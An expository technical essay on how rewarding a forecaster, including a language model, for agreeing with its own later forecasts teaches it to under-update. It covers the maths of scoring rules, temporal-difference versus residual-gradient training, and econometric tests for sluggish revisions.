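# Belief stickiness: how rewarding a forecaster for agreeing with its later self teaches it to update too little

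## Revising a forecast, and what it means to revise too little

Belief stickiness is the tendency to move a stated probability less than new evidence warrants. Economists call it underreaction, and a plainer name is under-updating. Both people and language models can have this tendency, and one training method might instil it in models. In that method, a model answers the same question on several dates before the outcome is known, and earns more reward the closer its earlier answers are to its later ones.

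In an invented example, a forecaster estimates the probability that a central bank will cut interest rates by June. On 1 March the evidence supports 30%, and the forecaster says 30%. On 10 March new inflation figures come out, and the evidence now supports 80%, but the forecaster says 40%.

The probabilities that one forecaster gives for one question on successive dates form a *forecast sequence*, which so far runs 30%, 40%. A *revision* is the change from one forecast in the sequence to the next, in this case 10 points. The *warranted revision* is the change that the new evidence justifies, from the old correct probability to the new one, and that is 50 points. The share of the warranted revision that the forecaster makes is the *response fraction*, k:

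k = (40 − 30) / (80 − 30) = 0.2

A forecaster with k = 1 has moved as far as the news justifies. A k below 1 means under-updating, and a k above 1 means *overreaction*. For example, a jump to 95% would have given k = 1.3.

"Correct" here means correct given the evidence on that date, so 80% was still the right forecast on 10 March even if the bank ends up leaving rates alone. By Bayes' rule, going from 30% to 80% makes sense if the inflation figures were about nine times as likely with a cut coming as without one. A forecaster who stops at 40% has treated them as only about one and a half times as likely.

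Under-updating means systematically revising too little. One low k doesn't establish that, since anyone can misread a single report. A forecaster's k may also vary with the strength of the evidence. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found in an experiment and in betting and financial markets that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. An average over all news could therefore look about right because the two errors offset each other.

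*Anchoring*, a narrower idea, is a pull toward a number the forecaster has already seen or stated, whether or not that number is informative. It can cause a low k, because the forecaster starts from the old 30% and doesn't move far enough away from it. But a forecaster who never read the inflation figures, or didn't believe them, would also end up near 40% without any anchor.

Sequences like this one are now a standard way to test language models. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turns 1,568 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket into series of dated steps, usually three to ten per question. At each step, a model can search only news published up to that date, and then it gives a probability. Accuracy rises as events unfold, at least for models that can search the news.

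### What a wrong forecast costs

To say that 40% is worse than 80%, one needs a way of scoring probabilities against what happens. The usual choice goes back to Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, a short article from the US Weather Bureau. For a yes-or-no question, write the outcome as 1 or 0, subtract the forecast and square the difference. Lower is better. (Brier added up the squares for "rain" and "no rain", so the original score runs from 0 to 2; the version in common use now counts one of them and runs from 0 to 1.)

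Suppose the true chance of a rate cut is 80%. The expected scores of three possible answers are:

- say 80%: 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16
- say 40%: 0.8 × 0.6² + 0.2 × 0.4² = 0.32
- say 100%: 0.8 × 0² + 0.2 × 1² = 0.20

Answering 80% gives the lowest expected Brier score. If p is the true probability and q the stated one, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term reflects the uncertainty of the event, which the forecaster can't change. The second is the penalty for stating a probability other than p. The sticky forecaster is off by 0.4, so its penalty is 0.4², or 0.16.

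A score with this property is a *proper scoring rule*. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the distribution they actually believe, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. Brier also wanted a verification scheme that would "influence the forecaster in no undesirable way". Brier's worked example shows that never changing a forecast can worsen the score. Over ten forecasts of rain, a real forecaster scored 0.19 on the original scale, where lower is better. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so the best constant forecast was 30%, which would have scored 0.42.

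All of this holds on average, but the sticky forecaster can score better on a single question. One time in five the bank doesn't cut, and then the sticky forecast of 40% scores 0.16 while the correct forecast of 80% scores 0.64.

### Movement without a known direction

A good forecaster who says 30% today may be quite sure that the number will be different next week, but cannot expect it to be higher or lower on average. A forecaster who expects to say 50% next week already has reason to say more than 30% now.

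In the rate-cut question, say there is a one-in-three chance on 1 March that the inflation figures will justify a forecast of 80%, and a two-in-three chance that they will justify 5%. The average of tomorrow's forecasts is then 80/3 + 2 × 5/3 = 30. The forecast will certainly move from 30%, either up by 50 points or down by 25, but the expected change is zero. The *martingale property* is that the expected next forecast equals the present one. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) writes it for language models as E[Δb | b = p] = 0, where b is the present belief and Δb is the coming change. The equation has to hold for every p.

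Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, give an example with two coin tosses. Before the first toss, the chance of two heads is 25%. After the first toss, it is equally likely to be 50% or 0%, which still averages 25%. A rational observer who saw heads and then tails would report 25%, 50% and 0%, even though that sequence looks jumpy.

Under-updating breaks the property. After the inflation figures, the sticky forecaster forecasts 40%, while the evidence supports 80%. If the forecaster eventually reaches the truth, its remaining revisions must raise the forecast by a total of 40 points on average. An outsider who knows about the habit can predict the direction of those revisions and could exploit it.

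But a forecaster can satisfy this property and still forecast badly. Someone who says 30% every day, whatever the news, has an expected change of zero every day until the question resolves. In less extreme cases too, forecasts can become more consistent without becoming more accurate. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested models against ten rules of probability, including the averaging rule used above (the probability of an event must equal the weighted average of its probabilities with and without some further fact). Models with more consistent answers tended to be more accurate. But when the team adjusted a model's answers to make them consistent, the answers followed the rules used for the adjustment more closely and got no more accurate.

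### Why anyone trains on later forecasts

A proper scoring rule applied to real outcomes gives a limited training signal, because outcomes come late and each carries little information. A forecast about June, for example, can't be scored until June. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, give the example of presidential elections, which happen every four years and produce only a win or a loss, however close the race was. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, adds that a final yes or no reveals little about which step of a model's research helped.

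In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2026) tried to isolate the effect of the noise using school arithmetic problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. A small language model rewarded for getting close to the answer was right about 75% of the time after training. Levy then treated each answer as a percentage and replaced it with a weighted coin flip, so that a problem with the answer 60 had a 60% chance of being marked as 100 and was otherwise marked as 0. Models trained on the flips were right about 65% of the time, slightly below the 67.5% of a model rewarded only for the format of its reply. In a separate attempt using real questions and outcomes, the models ended up answering 50% to every question.

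That overstates the case against training on outcomes. In a note of October 2026, Levy wrote that a normalising step in the training algorithm, since found to harm calibration, weakens the outcome-based results. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on resolved questions with proper scoring rules, improving its Brier score by 27% and halving its calibration error. Training on outcomes can therefore work, but outcomes are slow to arrive and a model may need many of them.

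A later forecast is available sooner than the outcome and rests on more evidence than the earlier forecast. Lee and colleagues propose asking the model again after some news has come in and using the new answer as the training label for the original question. They note that repeating the original forecast would teach the model nothing, whereas the later one reflects what happened in between. The method can also be used for questions that never resolve cleanly, such as whether ChatGPT has been good for English teaching.

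In the rate-cut example, a correct later forecast is a less noisy label for the 1 March forecast than the outcome is. The outcome is 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.21. A correct forecast made on 10 March is either 0.80 or 0.05, with the same average of 0.30 but a variance of only 0.125. The variance is lower because the 10 March forecast doesn't depend on chance events between then and June.

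If the later forecast is biased, training the earlier one to match it teaches it the same bias. Lee and colleagues simulated the trade-off between bias and noise using prediction-market forecasts in place of a model's own. As training labels, early forecasts were the least noisy but the most biased, and actual outcomes were the reverse. Forecasts made between those two points could work best when there was a moderate number of similar questions to learn from. This supports the idea in principle, but it is little evidence of how good a given model's later forecasts would be.

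### Sutton's weather forecaster

Training a forecaster on its own later forecasts is an old idea. *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) gives the example of a weatherman who predicts each day whether it will rain on Saturday. His forecast is 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday. The conventional learning method waits until Saturday, then compares each of the week's forecasts with Saturday's weather. The alternative, which Sutton named temporal-difference learning, compares Monday's forecast with Tuesday's and immediately raises the prediction for days that look like Monday. With a step size of one tenth, the 50% becomes 52.5%. The method adjusts Tuesday's prediction toward Wednesday's in the same way, and so on through the week. No forecast follows the last one before Saturday, so the method adjusts that one according to whether it rains.

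A forecaster can learn more from a later estimate than from the actual outcome. Sutton gives the example of a board game in which a player reaches an unfamiliar position, which leads to a position known from long experience to lose 90% of the time, and then happens to win. Learning from the outcome would lead the player to rate the unfamiliar position as winning, while learning from the next position would lead the player to rate it as bad, which is sounder because the win came from later luck.

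Sutton supported this with a simulated random walk, where the task was to predict from each of five positions whether the walk would end on the right or the left. Over 100 training sets of ten walks each, learning from outcomes alone gave the worst predictions of all the methods compared. Sutton also proved that the simplest temporal-difference rule converges, on average, to the true probabilities if the next state depends only on the present one, every run ends and the learning updates are small enough. *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning* (2023) proves that, with enough data, learning from outcomes never estimates a state's value more precisely than temporal-difference learning does. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the drawback of temporal-difference learning as bias, since the target is the learner's own current estimate, and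 the bias shrinks as the estimates improve.

Training an earlier prediction to match a later one is known to fail when the later one leaves out something that matters. Suppose a bad position in a game always leads to a win when the player reaches it from a particular unfamiliar position. If the later prediction doesn't take into account how the player got there, it will be too pessimistic, and training will make the earlier prediction too pessimistic as well. The same problem would arise if a forecaster forgot in April something it knew in March.

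The method suits event forecasting. Sutton and Tanner (2015), in *Temporal-Difference Networks*, describe it as applicable whenever a learner makes several predictions of the same event over time. Monday's forecast moves toward Tuesday's. This is *one-way training*: the later forecast serves as a fixed target and only the earlier one changes. In a neural network the same weights produce both forecasts, so the programmer has to add an instruction, the *stop-gradient*, that keeps this part of the training from adjusting the target. Without it, each forecast moves toward the other, which is called *two-way training*. An *agreement reward* is any training signal that increases as the two forecasts get closer, and it can be used in either kind of training.

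### Two ways to agree

Sutton's weatherman eventually sees Saturday's weather, so his last forecast can be corrected against it. Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program, the earliest known use of the method, had no such check. It adjusted its evaluation of each position toward its evaluation of a later one, but never tied the evaluation of the last position to who had won. Samuel pointed out that a function that gives every position the same value satisfies such a scheme perfectly. He also saw the program get worse during long sessions of play against itself, and found that it improved again after its largest weight was set back to zero. Sutton guesses that this may have moved the program away from evaluations that hardly changed and had little to do with winning. One-way training therefore also needs an outcome at the end of the chain.

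Two-way training also pushes the later forecast to agree with the earlier one. If the forecaster carelessly says 50% on 1 March, when the evidence supports 30%, and then correctly says 80% or 5% on 10 March, the expected squared gap between the two forecasts is 0.165. Learning to say 30% on 1 March reduces it to 0.125, which is the improvement the reward is meant to produce. No early forecast can reduce it further, because the remaining gap comes from news that arrives after 1 March. The later forecast still can, by updating too little. If the forecaster moves only a fifth of the way on 10 March, from 30% to 40% or 25%, the expected squared gap falls to 0.005, and if it stays at 30% whatever the figures are, the gap is zero.

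## How an agreement reward shrinks later revisions

The squared gap between two forecasts mixes an error that training should remove with movement that it should leave alone. Call the forecast before the news p0 and the forecast after it p1, and average over all the news that might arrive:

E[(p0 − p1)²] = (p0 − E[p1])² + Var(p1)

The term (p0 − E[p1])² is zero when the earlier forecast equals the average of the possible later ones. Var(p1), the variance of the later forecast, comes from the forecaster responding to news. In the rate-cut example, correcting the careless 50% removed the first term, and updating too little shrank the second.

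### Moving one forecast, or both

Let q0 and q1 be the correct probabilities before and after the news, and let Y be the outcome, 1 or 0. Correct probabilities have the martingale property, so q0 = E[q1].

One-way training changes only the earlier forecast, p0, and its optimum is p0 = E[p1]. Something else has to set the later forecast, p1. If that is a Brier score against the outcome, then p1 = q1 and p0 = E[q1] = q0, so both forecasts are right.

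If the reward used the plain distance between the forecasts instead of the squared distance, it would move p0 to the median of the later forecasts rather than their mean. The right forecast after the inflation figures is 5% two times in three, so the median is 5%. The forecaster would therefore learn to say 5% on 1 March, even though the right forecast that day is 30%.

Two-way training changes both forecasts to lower

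w(p0 − p1)² + (p1 − Y)²

where w is the weight on agreement relative to the outcome. The only part of the expected Brier score that depends on the forecast is (p1 − q1)², so the best p1 minimises w(p0 − p1)² + (p1 − q1)². Setting the slope with respect to p1 to zero gives w(p1 − p0) + (p1 − q1) = 0, or

p1 = (w p0 + q1) / (1 + w)

So the later forecast ends up as a weighted average of the old forecast and the right answer, an averaging rule that Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, also states for models that score text. The earlier forecast still settles at E[p1]. Averaging the formula over the news gives E[p1] = (w p0 + q0) / (1 + w), and the only p0 that equals this is q0. Subtracting p0 from p1 then leaves

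p1 − p0 = (q1 − q0) / (1 + w), so k = 1 / (1 + w)

With w = 1, the forecaster makes half of every warranted revision. In the rate-cut question, it forecasts 30% on 1 March, then 55% if the evidence supports 80%, or 17.5% if the evidence supports 5%. With w = 4, k is 0.2, and the forecaster gives the sticky forecaster's 40% when the evidence supports 80%. The 1 March forecast is correct in every case, so checking only first forecasts won't reveal the problem. Because that forecast is already correct, also scoring it against the outcome doesn't change k.

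The derivation assumes that training runs to completion and that the model can attach any probability to any piece of news, so a real network won't match the exact numbers. But any positive weight on the agreement term still pulls k below 1. This is because the Brier score is at its minimum at k = 1, so lowering k slightly barely raises the score, while the agreement term improves at a steady rate.

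Economists have proposed a similar trade-off for people. *Forecast Smoothing and the Optimal Under-Utilization of Information at the Federal Reserve* (Scotese, 1994) argues that forecasters who worry about their reputation may want to smooth their revisions as well as reduce their errors.

### The A-split

Reinforcement learning, which trains systems by reward, has a minimal example of the problem. *Off-policy methods with approximation*, lecture slides for chapter 11 of Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (second edition), credits it to Dayan (1992). Every run starts in state A. Half the time it goes to B, which always ends in a 1, and half the time to C, which always ends in a 0. In forecasting terms, A is the question before the news, and the move to B or C is the news that settles it.

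The correct forecasts are 1/2 at A, 1 at B and 0 at C. Temporal-difference learning, which is one-way, produces these forecasts. Two-way training with equal weights produces 1/2, 3/4 and 1/4, so the forecast at B is too low even though the answer there is certain.

With the correct forecasts, the sequence jumps by 1/2 when the news arrives and doesn't move at the outcome, so the squared differences add up to 1/4. With the shrunken forecasts, it moves by 1/4 both times, and the squares add up to only 1/8. Two small moves give a smaller sum of squares than one large move over the same distance. The shrinkage doesn't come from a lack of capacity, because the learner in this example keeps a separate number for each state and could store the correct ones. More data wouldn't help either, because 3/4 and 1/4 exactly minimize the wrong objective.

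The loss in accuracy follows from k. After the news the forecaster is off by q1 − p1 = (1 − k)(q1 − q0), so its expected Brier score is worse by

(1 − k)² × Var(q1)

In the A-split, q1 is 1 or 0 with equal chance, its variance is 1/4, and the added loss is (1/2)² × 1/4 = 1/16. In the rate-cut question the variance is 0.125, which gives:

| Weight on agreement | k | Forecast when 80% is right | Forecast when 5% is right | Added Brier loss |
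|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 80% | 5% | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 70% | 10% | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 55% | 17.5% | 0.031 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 40% | 25% | 0.080 |
| agreement only | 0 | 30% | 30% | 0.125 |

A forecaster that updates correctly has an expected Brier score of 0.085 on 10 March. One that never revises scores 0.21, the same as a correct forecaster would have scored on 1 March, so the news has not improved its score. A forecaster that leaves out a fifth of every revision scores only 0.005 worse than the correct one, which would be easy to miss when comparing average scores.

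A forecaster that misreads news at random should shrink its revisions somewhat. If a model gives 70% one time and 90% the next on the same evidence, it should stay closer to its earlier forecast. But outcome training already teaches the right amount of shrinkage, because a forecaster that doesn't correct for the noise in its own readings gets a worse Brier score. The agreement term adds shrinkage beyond that amount.

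### When few questions have outcomes

Agreement rewards are most attractive for questions that haven't resolved, and those are the questions on which nothing holds the later forecast in place. Suppose that a fraction f of the training questions have outcomes and the forecaster can't tell which ones. The average objective is then w(p0 − p1)² + f(p1 − Y)², and

k = f / (f + w)

With w = 1 and one question in ten resolved, k is 1/11. The warranted rise of 50 points shrinks to about 4.5.

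With no outcomes, k is zero, and any forecast that never moves is optimal, whether it is 50% for every question or 30% for one and 70% for another. Samuel saw this trivial solution in the checkers program.

The final forecasts depend on the initial ones. Suppose a lookup table starts with the three correct forecasts for the rate-cut question: 30% on 1 March, 80% after one set of inflation figures and 5% after the other. Each step of two-way training moves the early forecast and one of the later ones toward each other by equal amounts, so the sum of the three numbers stays at 115. They stop moving when they all reach about 38%, and none of them is then correct.

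One-way training without outcomes doesn't cause this collapse in a lookup table, because it doesn't change the later forecasts. It also doesn't remove any stickiness they already had.

### Several dates after the news

A forecaster that answers every week can spread a revision over more forecasts. Suppose it gives n forecasts after the news and nothing further happens. Two-way training penalises only the difference between each forecast and the next, and the outcome comes at the end of the chain.

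The reward for each forecast in the middle depends only on how close it is to the forecasts before and after it, so its best value is the average of the two. This puts the forecasts on a straight line. With 30% before the news, 80% as the right answer and n = 4, equal weights give 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%. A single jump of 50 points has a squared size of 0.25, while the squares of five 10-point steps (the fifth runs from the last forecast to the average outcome) add up to 0.05.

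One-way training on the same chain produces a forecast of 80% on all four dates, because the outcome sets the last forecast and each forecast sets the one before it, back to the day of the news.

On the straight line, the first forecast after the news makes only a fifth of the warranted revision, although the weight on agreement is no higher than the weight on the outcome. For a general weight w, the share is

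k = 1 / (n + w)

which reduces to the earlier formula when n = 1. If the forecaster answers every day for 30 days, its first move is less than two points.

Lowering the weight doesn't fix this. As w approaches zero with n = 4, the path becomes 42.5%, 55%, 67.5% and 80%. The last forecast is now right, but the first still covers only a quarter of the distance. Only the last forecast is scored against the outcome. The others are rewarded only for agreeing with their neighbours, so for any given neighbours, a small weight leads to the same forecasts as a large one.

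If more news arrives along the way, the same formula applies to each item, with n counting the remaining forecasts, including the current one. A forecaster trained this way responds most slowly to news that arrives far from the deadline. With w = 1, it initially makes a tenth of the warranted update when nine forecasts remain, and half when only one remains.

Updating gradually may also move the forecast in the wrong direction. Suppose the forecaster has reached 50% on its way to 80% when a second report brings the correct probability back to 30%. Two forecasts remain, so the next one closes a third of the gap and is about 43%. A forecaster that had ignored both reports would still be at 30%, the correct probability.

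### The later forecast is an action too

The analysis so far assumes that training can differentiate the agreement term. Reinforcement learning on a language model usually works differently. The model samples an answer, a program computes a reward for it, and training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely. No gradient passes through the reward, so a stop-gradient has no effect, and the result depends on which answers get credit for the reward.

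Say the forecaster answered 30% on 1 March, and on 10 March the evidence supports 80%. The reward is minus the squared gap between the two forecasts, minus the Brier score. Some possible answers on 10 March earn, on average:

| Answer on 10 March | Agreement part | Outcome part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | −0.25 | −0.16 | −0.41 |
| 55% | −0.06 | −0.22 | −0.29 |
| 40% | −0.01 | −0.32 | −0.33 |
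| 30% | 0 | −0.41 | −0.41 |

The best answer is 55%, as the formula for k predicts. Ignoring the inflation figures gets the same reward as responding to them correctly. If the model samples 80% and 40% equally often, training will shift it toward answering 40%.

By default, both forecasts get credit for agreeing. A program can compute the agreement reward only after the second forecast exists, and reinforcement learning usually credits a reward to every action that came before it. To train only the earlier forecast to match the later one, the programmer has to give the agreement reward to the 1 March answer alone and train the 10 March answer on something else.

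The network can learn to stay close to its earlier forecast even when it can't see that number. The March evidence is usually still available in April, and the same network produces both forecasts, so it can learn to give roughly the answer it would have given before the latest news.

*AlphaBet* (2026) already uses reinforcement learning to train forecasting agents on events with three to ten dated steps. Suppose a similar set-up included an agreement reward, with equal weights and credit shared across dates. If news came just after the first step, the straight-line formula gives an initial response of between a third and a tenth of what the news warranted.

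*Time Is a Feature* (2025) tested an agreement reward on diffusion language models, which write an answer by refining a rough draft over many steps. It rewarded the models for keeping the meaning of the answer stable from step to step, without using correct answers as labels. After training, the answers varied less, and average scores were higher than those of models that had only had supervised training. No new evidence arrives between refining steps, though, so staying steady does not harm these models the way it would harm a forecaster, who has to respond to news. The result makes it plausible that an agreement reward would reduce the noise in a forecaster's answers as intended, but it does not show how the reward would affect the forecaster's response to news.

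### Residual-gradient and semi-gradient methods

In reinforcement learning, one-way training is called a *semi-gradient* method because it leaves out the part of the gradient that runs through the later prediction. Two-way training keeps that part and is called a *residual-gradient* method. Baird's *Residual Algorithms* (1995) introduced it.

Baird was trying to cure an instability. *Off-policy methods with approximation* illustrates it with a small example in which one adjustable number, a, determines two forecasts: the earlier one is a and the later one is 2a. If a is 10%, the forecasts are 10% and 20%. One-way training with a step size of one tenth raises the earlier forecast by a tenth of the gap, to 11%. Because this raises a, the later forecast also rises, to 22%, and the gap grows from 10 points to 11. The next step takes a to 12.1%. The gap keeps growing with each step, and in a system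 without an upper limit the forecasts grow forever.

Residual-gradient training can't diverge this way, because every step accounts for both predictions and moves downhill on a fixed objective. Baird's paper shows that it is guaranteed to converge but may learn very slowly, and proposes a family of mixtures of the two methods. The A-split is an example of what residual-gradient training can converge to.

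Baird's intended objective was the square of the Bellman residual, which is the difference between a prediction and the *average* of the predictions that could follow it. This square, (p0 − E[p1])², is the useful half of the split at the start, and it is zero when every forecast is right. That makes it a better objective than the squared gap between one forecast and the next. But a learner normally sees only one continuation, not the average, and squaring the gap to that continuation brings back Var(p1) and the reward for stickiness.

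A learner could estimate the right quantity from two independent continuations of the same starting point. A simulator can supply them by returning to that point and running again, but real news arrives only once. Even rerunning history might not be enough. If the statistics office had already compiled the inflation figures by 1 March but not published them, every rerun from that date would produce the same figures, and two-way training would give the same sticky forecasts as before.

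Experiments with neural networks also favour the one-way method. *An Experimental Comparison Between Temporal Difference and Residual Gradient* (Yin, Luo and colleagues, 2022) compares the two methods on tasks where a network learns the value of actions. When both had reduced the Bellman residual to a small value, the one-way method had learned better behaviour. The paper attributes much of the difference to the term that one-way training leaves out. These tasks involve choosing actions rather than forecasting, but the comparison shows that successive predictions can agree closely and still be bad.

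Temporal-difference learning, a form of one-way training, doesn't follow the gradient of any known objective, as *A Generalized Projected Bellman Error* (2021) notes. The lecture slides give Etienne Barnard's 1993 proof that no such objective exists. In one-way training with two forecasts, changing p1 changes the pull on p0, but changing p0 doesn't change the pull on p1. If both pulls came from a single objective, the two effects would have to be equal. The average gap between forecasts is therefore a poor measure of progress. In the A-split, the gap is larger for the correct forecasts than for the shrunken ones. More generally, the gap grows as a forecaster learns to use the news.

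### What a stop-gradient leaves open

A stop-gradient blocks the direct route to stickiness, but the later forecast can still move, because the two forecasts share weights.

In the example with a and 2a, sharing a parameter pushed the later forecast away from the earlier one. Swapping the two has the opposite effect. If the earlier forecast is 2a, the later one is a, and a is 10%, the forecasts start at 20% and 10%. One-way training lowers the earlier forecast by lowering a, which lowers the later forecast too. With a step size of one tenth, the forecasts become 16% and 8%, so the later forecast, which was supposed to be a fixed target, has lost a fifth of its value. Repeating the step moves both forecasts toward zero, where they agree perfectly.

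Drift through shared weights can exaggerate or shrink revisions, depending on how the network represents the two situations, so it has no built-in direction, unlike the two-way reward. Simultaneously training the later forecast on outcomes limits the drift. The runaway case requires repeatedly training on one pair of predictions without correcting what comes after them.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors* (Rojas and Lee, 2026) gives a more general account of how a network's actual movement can differ from the movement the training rule specifies. It separates two meanings of "temporal-difference error" that researchers have long used interchangeably. One is the gap between the target and the current prediction. The other is how far the prediction moves in a training step, divided by the step size. The two are always equal in a lookup table, where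 a gap of 50 points and a step size of one tenth move the forecast by 5 points. In a linear model, the movement also depends on the squared length of the list of numbers that describes the situation. If that squared length is 2, the same gap and step size move the forecast by 10 points.

Training on many examples at once adds another difference, because each example also moves the predictions for the others to the extent that their descriptions overlap. For networks with nonlinear layers, Rojas and Lee found no general formula. On the Atari game Breakout, the two errors differed more in a network of 6.7 million parameters than in one of 0.4 million, and the difference shrank as learning settled. The difference also affected one algorithm that keeps a running estimate of its average reward, which could become unstable when it used the gap to the target. Using the actual movement instead reduced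 the problem.

Those experiments measure the prediction that training adjusts, but not the target that training is supposed to leave unchanged. Checking the target would mean training the forecaster on the 1 March question, then asking it the 10 March question again with the same news to see whether the answer is still 80%.

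## Tests that detect insufficient updating, and what each one misses

Average accuracy is a poor guide to stickiness, but economists have tests that use the revisions themselves. The A-split is convenient for trying these tests because its correct probabilities are obvious. After two-way training with equal weights, the forecaster starts at 1/2 and moves to 3/4 or 1/4 when the news settles the question. The outcome, 1 or 0, follows. The forecaster's response fraction k is 1/2.

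### Correlation between successive revisions

Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, calls a forecast efficient if it contains all the information available when the forecaster made it. A revision to an efficient forecast reflects only news, so earlier revisions can't predict it:

Corr(p2 − p1, p1 − p0) = 0

A positive correlation means that rises tend to follow rises, as they would if the forecaster were still working through old news. (Nordhaus found one in 50 of 51 tests on economic and energy forecasts.)

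If the outcome counts as the last forecast in the A-split, the two revisions are both +1/4 or both −1/4, so their correlation is 1. Without the outcome, there is only one revision, so there is no correlation to compute. If the forecaster answers three times after the news, its forecasts go 1/2, 5/8, 3/4, 7/8 when the outcome will be 1, and 1/2, 3/8, 1/4, 1/8 when it will be 0. The steps within each sequence are equal, so the correlation is again 1, and this time the test works before the question resolves.

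News keeps arriving, which lowers the correlation between successive revisions. Suppose each new forecast closes a share k of the gap between the last forecast and the currently correct probability. A share 1 − k of the gap remains, and a regression of each revision on the one before it has a slope of 1 − k. With k = 1/2, a rise of 10 points is followed, on average, by a further rise of 5.

Testing for correlation between successive revisions detects insufficient updating only if the forecaster later makes up what it left out. A forecaster that makes half of each warranted revision and never makes up the rest will pass, because the correct revisions are uncorrelated and halving them leaves them uncorrelated. Its error shows only in the jump from its last forecast to the outcome.

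Averaging several forecasters can also produce a correlation that none of them has individually. Say half of a panel of models reads the inflation figures on 10 March and the other half reads them a week later. Each model jumps from 30% to 80% as soon as it reads them, but the panel's average goes from 30% to 55% to 80%. In *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020) report a reversal of this kind among economists, who typically overreact individually while their consensus underreacts. A test of whether a model is sticky should therefore use that model's own forecasts rather than a pooled average.

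### Regressing the error on the revision

Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, use the revision to predict the forecast's eventual error:

Y − p1 = a + b(p1 − p0) + noise

If upward revisions tend to come before outcomes above the forecast, the forecaster should have revised the forecast further. In *What Can We Learn From Revisions to the Greenbook Forecasts?*, Messina, Sinclair and Stekler (2014) take a positive b to mean that the forecaster left out part of the new information, a negative b to mean that the forecaster overadjusted, and a nonzero a to mean that the forecasts are generally too high or too low.

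When the first forecast is correct and the forecaster makes a share k of the warranted revision, the revision is k(q1 − q0). The error is the part left out, (1 − k)(q1 − q0), plus chance. Dividing one by the other gives

b = (1 − k) / k

In the A-split, a revision of 1/4 is followed by an error of 1/4, so b is 1. Solving the formula for k gives k = 1/(1 + b). Two-way training with weight w gives k = 1/(1 + w) when there is one forecast after the news, so b equals w in that case. If training worked exactly as derived, an outsider could calculate w, the weight on agreement, from the forecasts and outcomes alone.

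Outcomes are noisy, though. In the rate-cut question, a forecaster with k = 0.8 has a true slope of 0.25, and it takes about 70 independent questions like that one to put a slope of that size two standard errors from zero. Questions that share news aren't independent, so more would be needed in practice.

Opposite errors can also cancel in a single slope. Suppose a forecaster overreacts to weak evidence and underreacts to strong evidence, as the people studied by Augenblick and colleagues did. It moves 30 points when the evidence warrants 40, and 20 points when the evidence warrants 10. If both cases are equally common, the pooled slope is 0.08, which implies a k of 0.93 and looks nearly right. Separate regressions give 0.33 for the 30-point revisions and −0.5 for the 20-point ones. Messina and colleagues let the coefficients differ between recessions and normal times because errors in the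 two periods could cancel in a similar way.

### Movement and uncertainty

The third test adds up how much a forecaster moves and compares the total with how much it learns. Augenblick and Rabin define the two quantities as

movement = sum of (next forecast − present forecast)²

uncertainty reduction = p(1 − p) at the start − p(1 − p) at the end

If a forecaster updates correctly, its movement (the sum of the squared changes in its forecast) equals its initial uncertainty on average. In the example of two coin tosses, the forecast of two heads starts at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16. Two of the four possible sequences have a movement of 5/16 and the other two have 1/16, so the average is 3/16. The changes have to be squared because the initial forecast doesn't determine the average sum of their absolute sizes.

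The sticky forecaster in the A-split starts with an uncertainty of 1/4 and ends with none. Its movement is only 1/16 + 1/16 = 1/8, half of what it should be. In general, once the outcome is in,

movement − uncertainty reduction = −2k(1 − k) × Var(q1)

For the A-split, that is −2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/4 = −1/8. Slower paths fall further short. With three forecasts after the news, there are four steps of 1/8 and the movement is only 1/16.

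This test has more in common with the regression than it seems to. Both depend on the average product of the revision and the later error, (p1 − p0)(Y − p1), which is k(1 − k) × Var(q1). The regression divides that product by the average squared revision, and the movement test multiplies it by −2. The product is small when k is close to 1, because little error remains, but it is also small when k is close to 0, because there is hardly any revision. For the A-split:

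| k | Regression slope b | Movement | Movement − uncertainty reduction | Added Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.17 | −0.08 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.125 | −0.125 | 0.0625 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 0.17 | −0.08 | 0.16 |
| 0 | undefined | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

The movement test gives the same result for a forecaster that makes 80% of each warranted revision and one that makes 20%, although the second loses 16 times as much accuracy. The regression distinguishes the two, but its estimates become erratic when the forecaster makes only a small fraction of each warranted revision, because it then divides by a very small number.

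Most of the test's power comes from the outcome. Before the outcome is known, the sticky forecaster has moved by 1/16 and its uncertainty has fallen by the same amount, from 1/4 to 3/16, so it passes. The same problem arises beyond the A-split. A forecaster that shrinks every revision by the same factor produces the sequence that a perfect forecaster with weaker evidence would produce, so no test of the sequence alone can distinguish them.

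For a single step from p to p′, movement minus uncertainty reduction equals (2p − 1)(p − p′). This is positive when forecasts drift toward 50% and negative when they drift away. It is zero when p = 50%, so a forecaster that moved from 50% to 75% on every question would pass the test.

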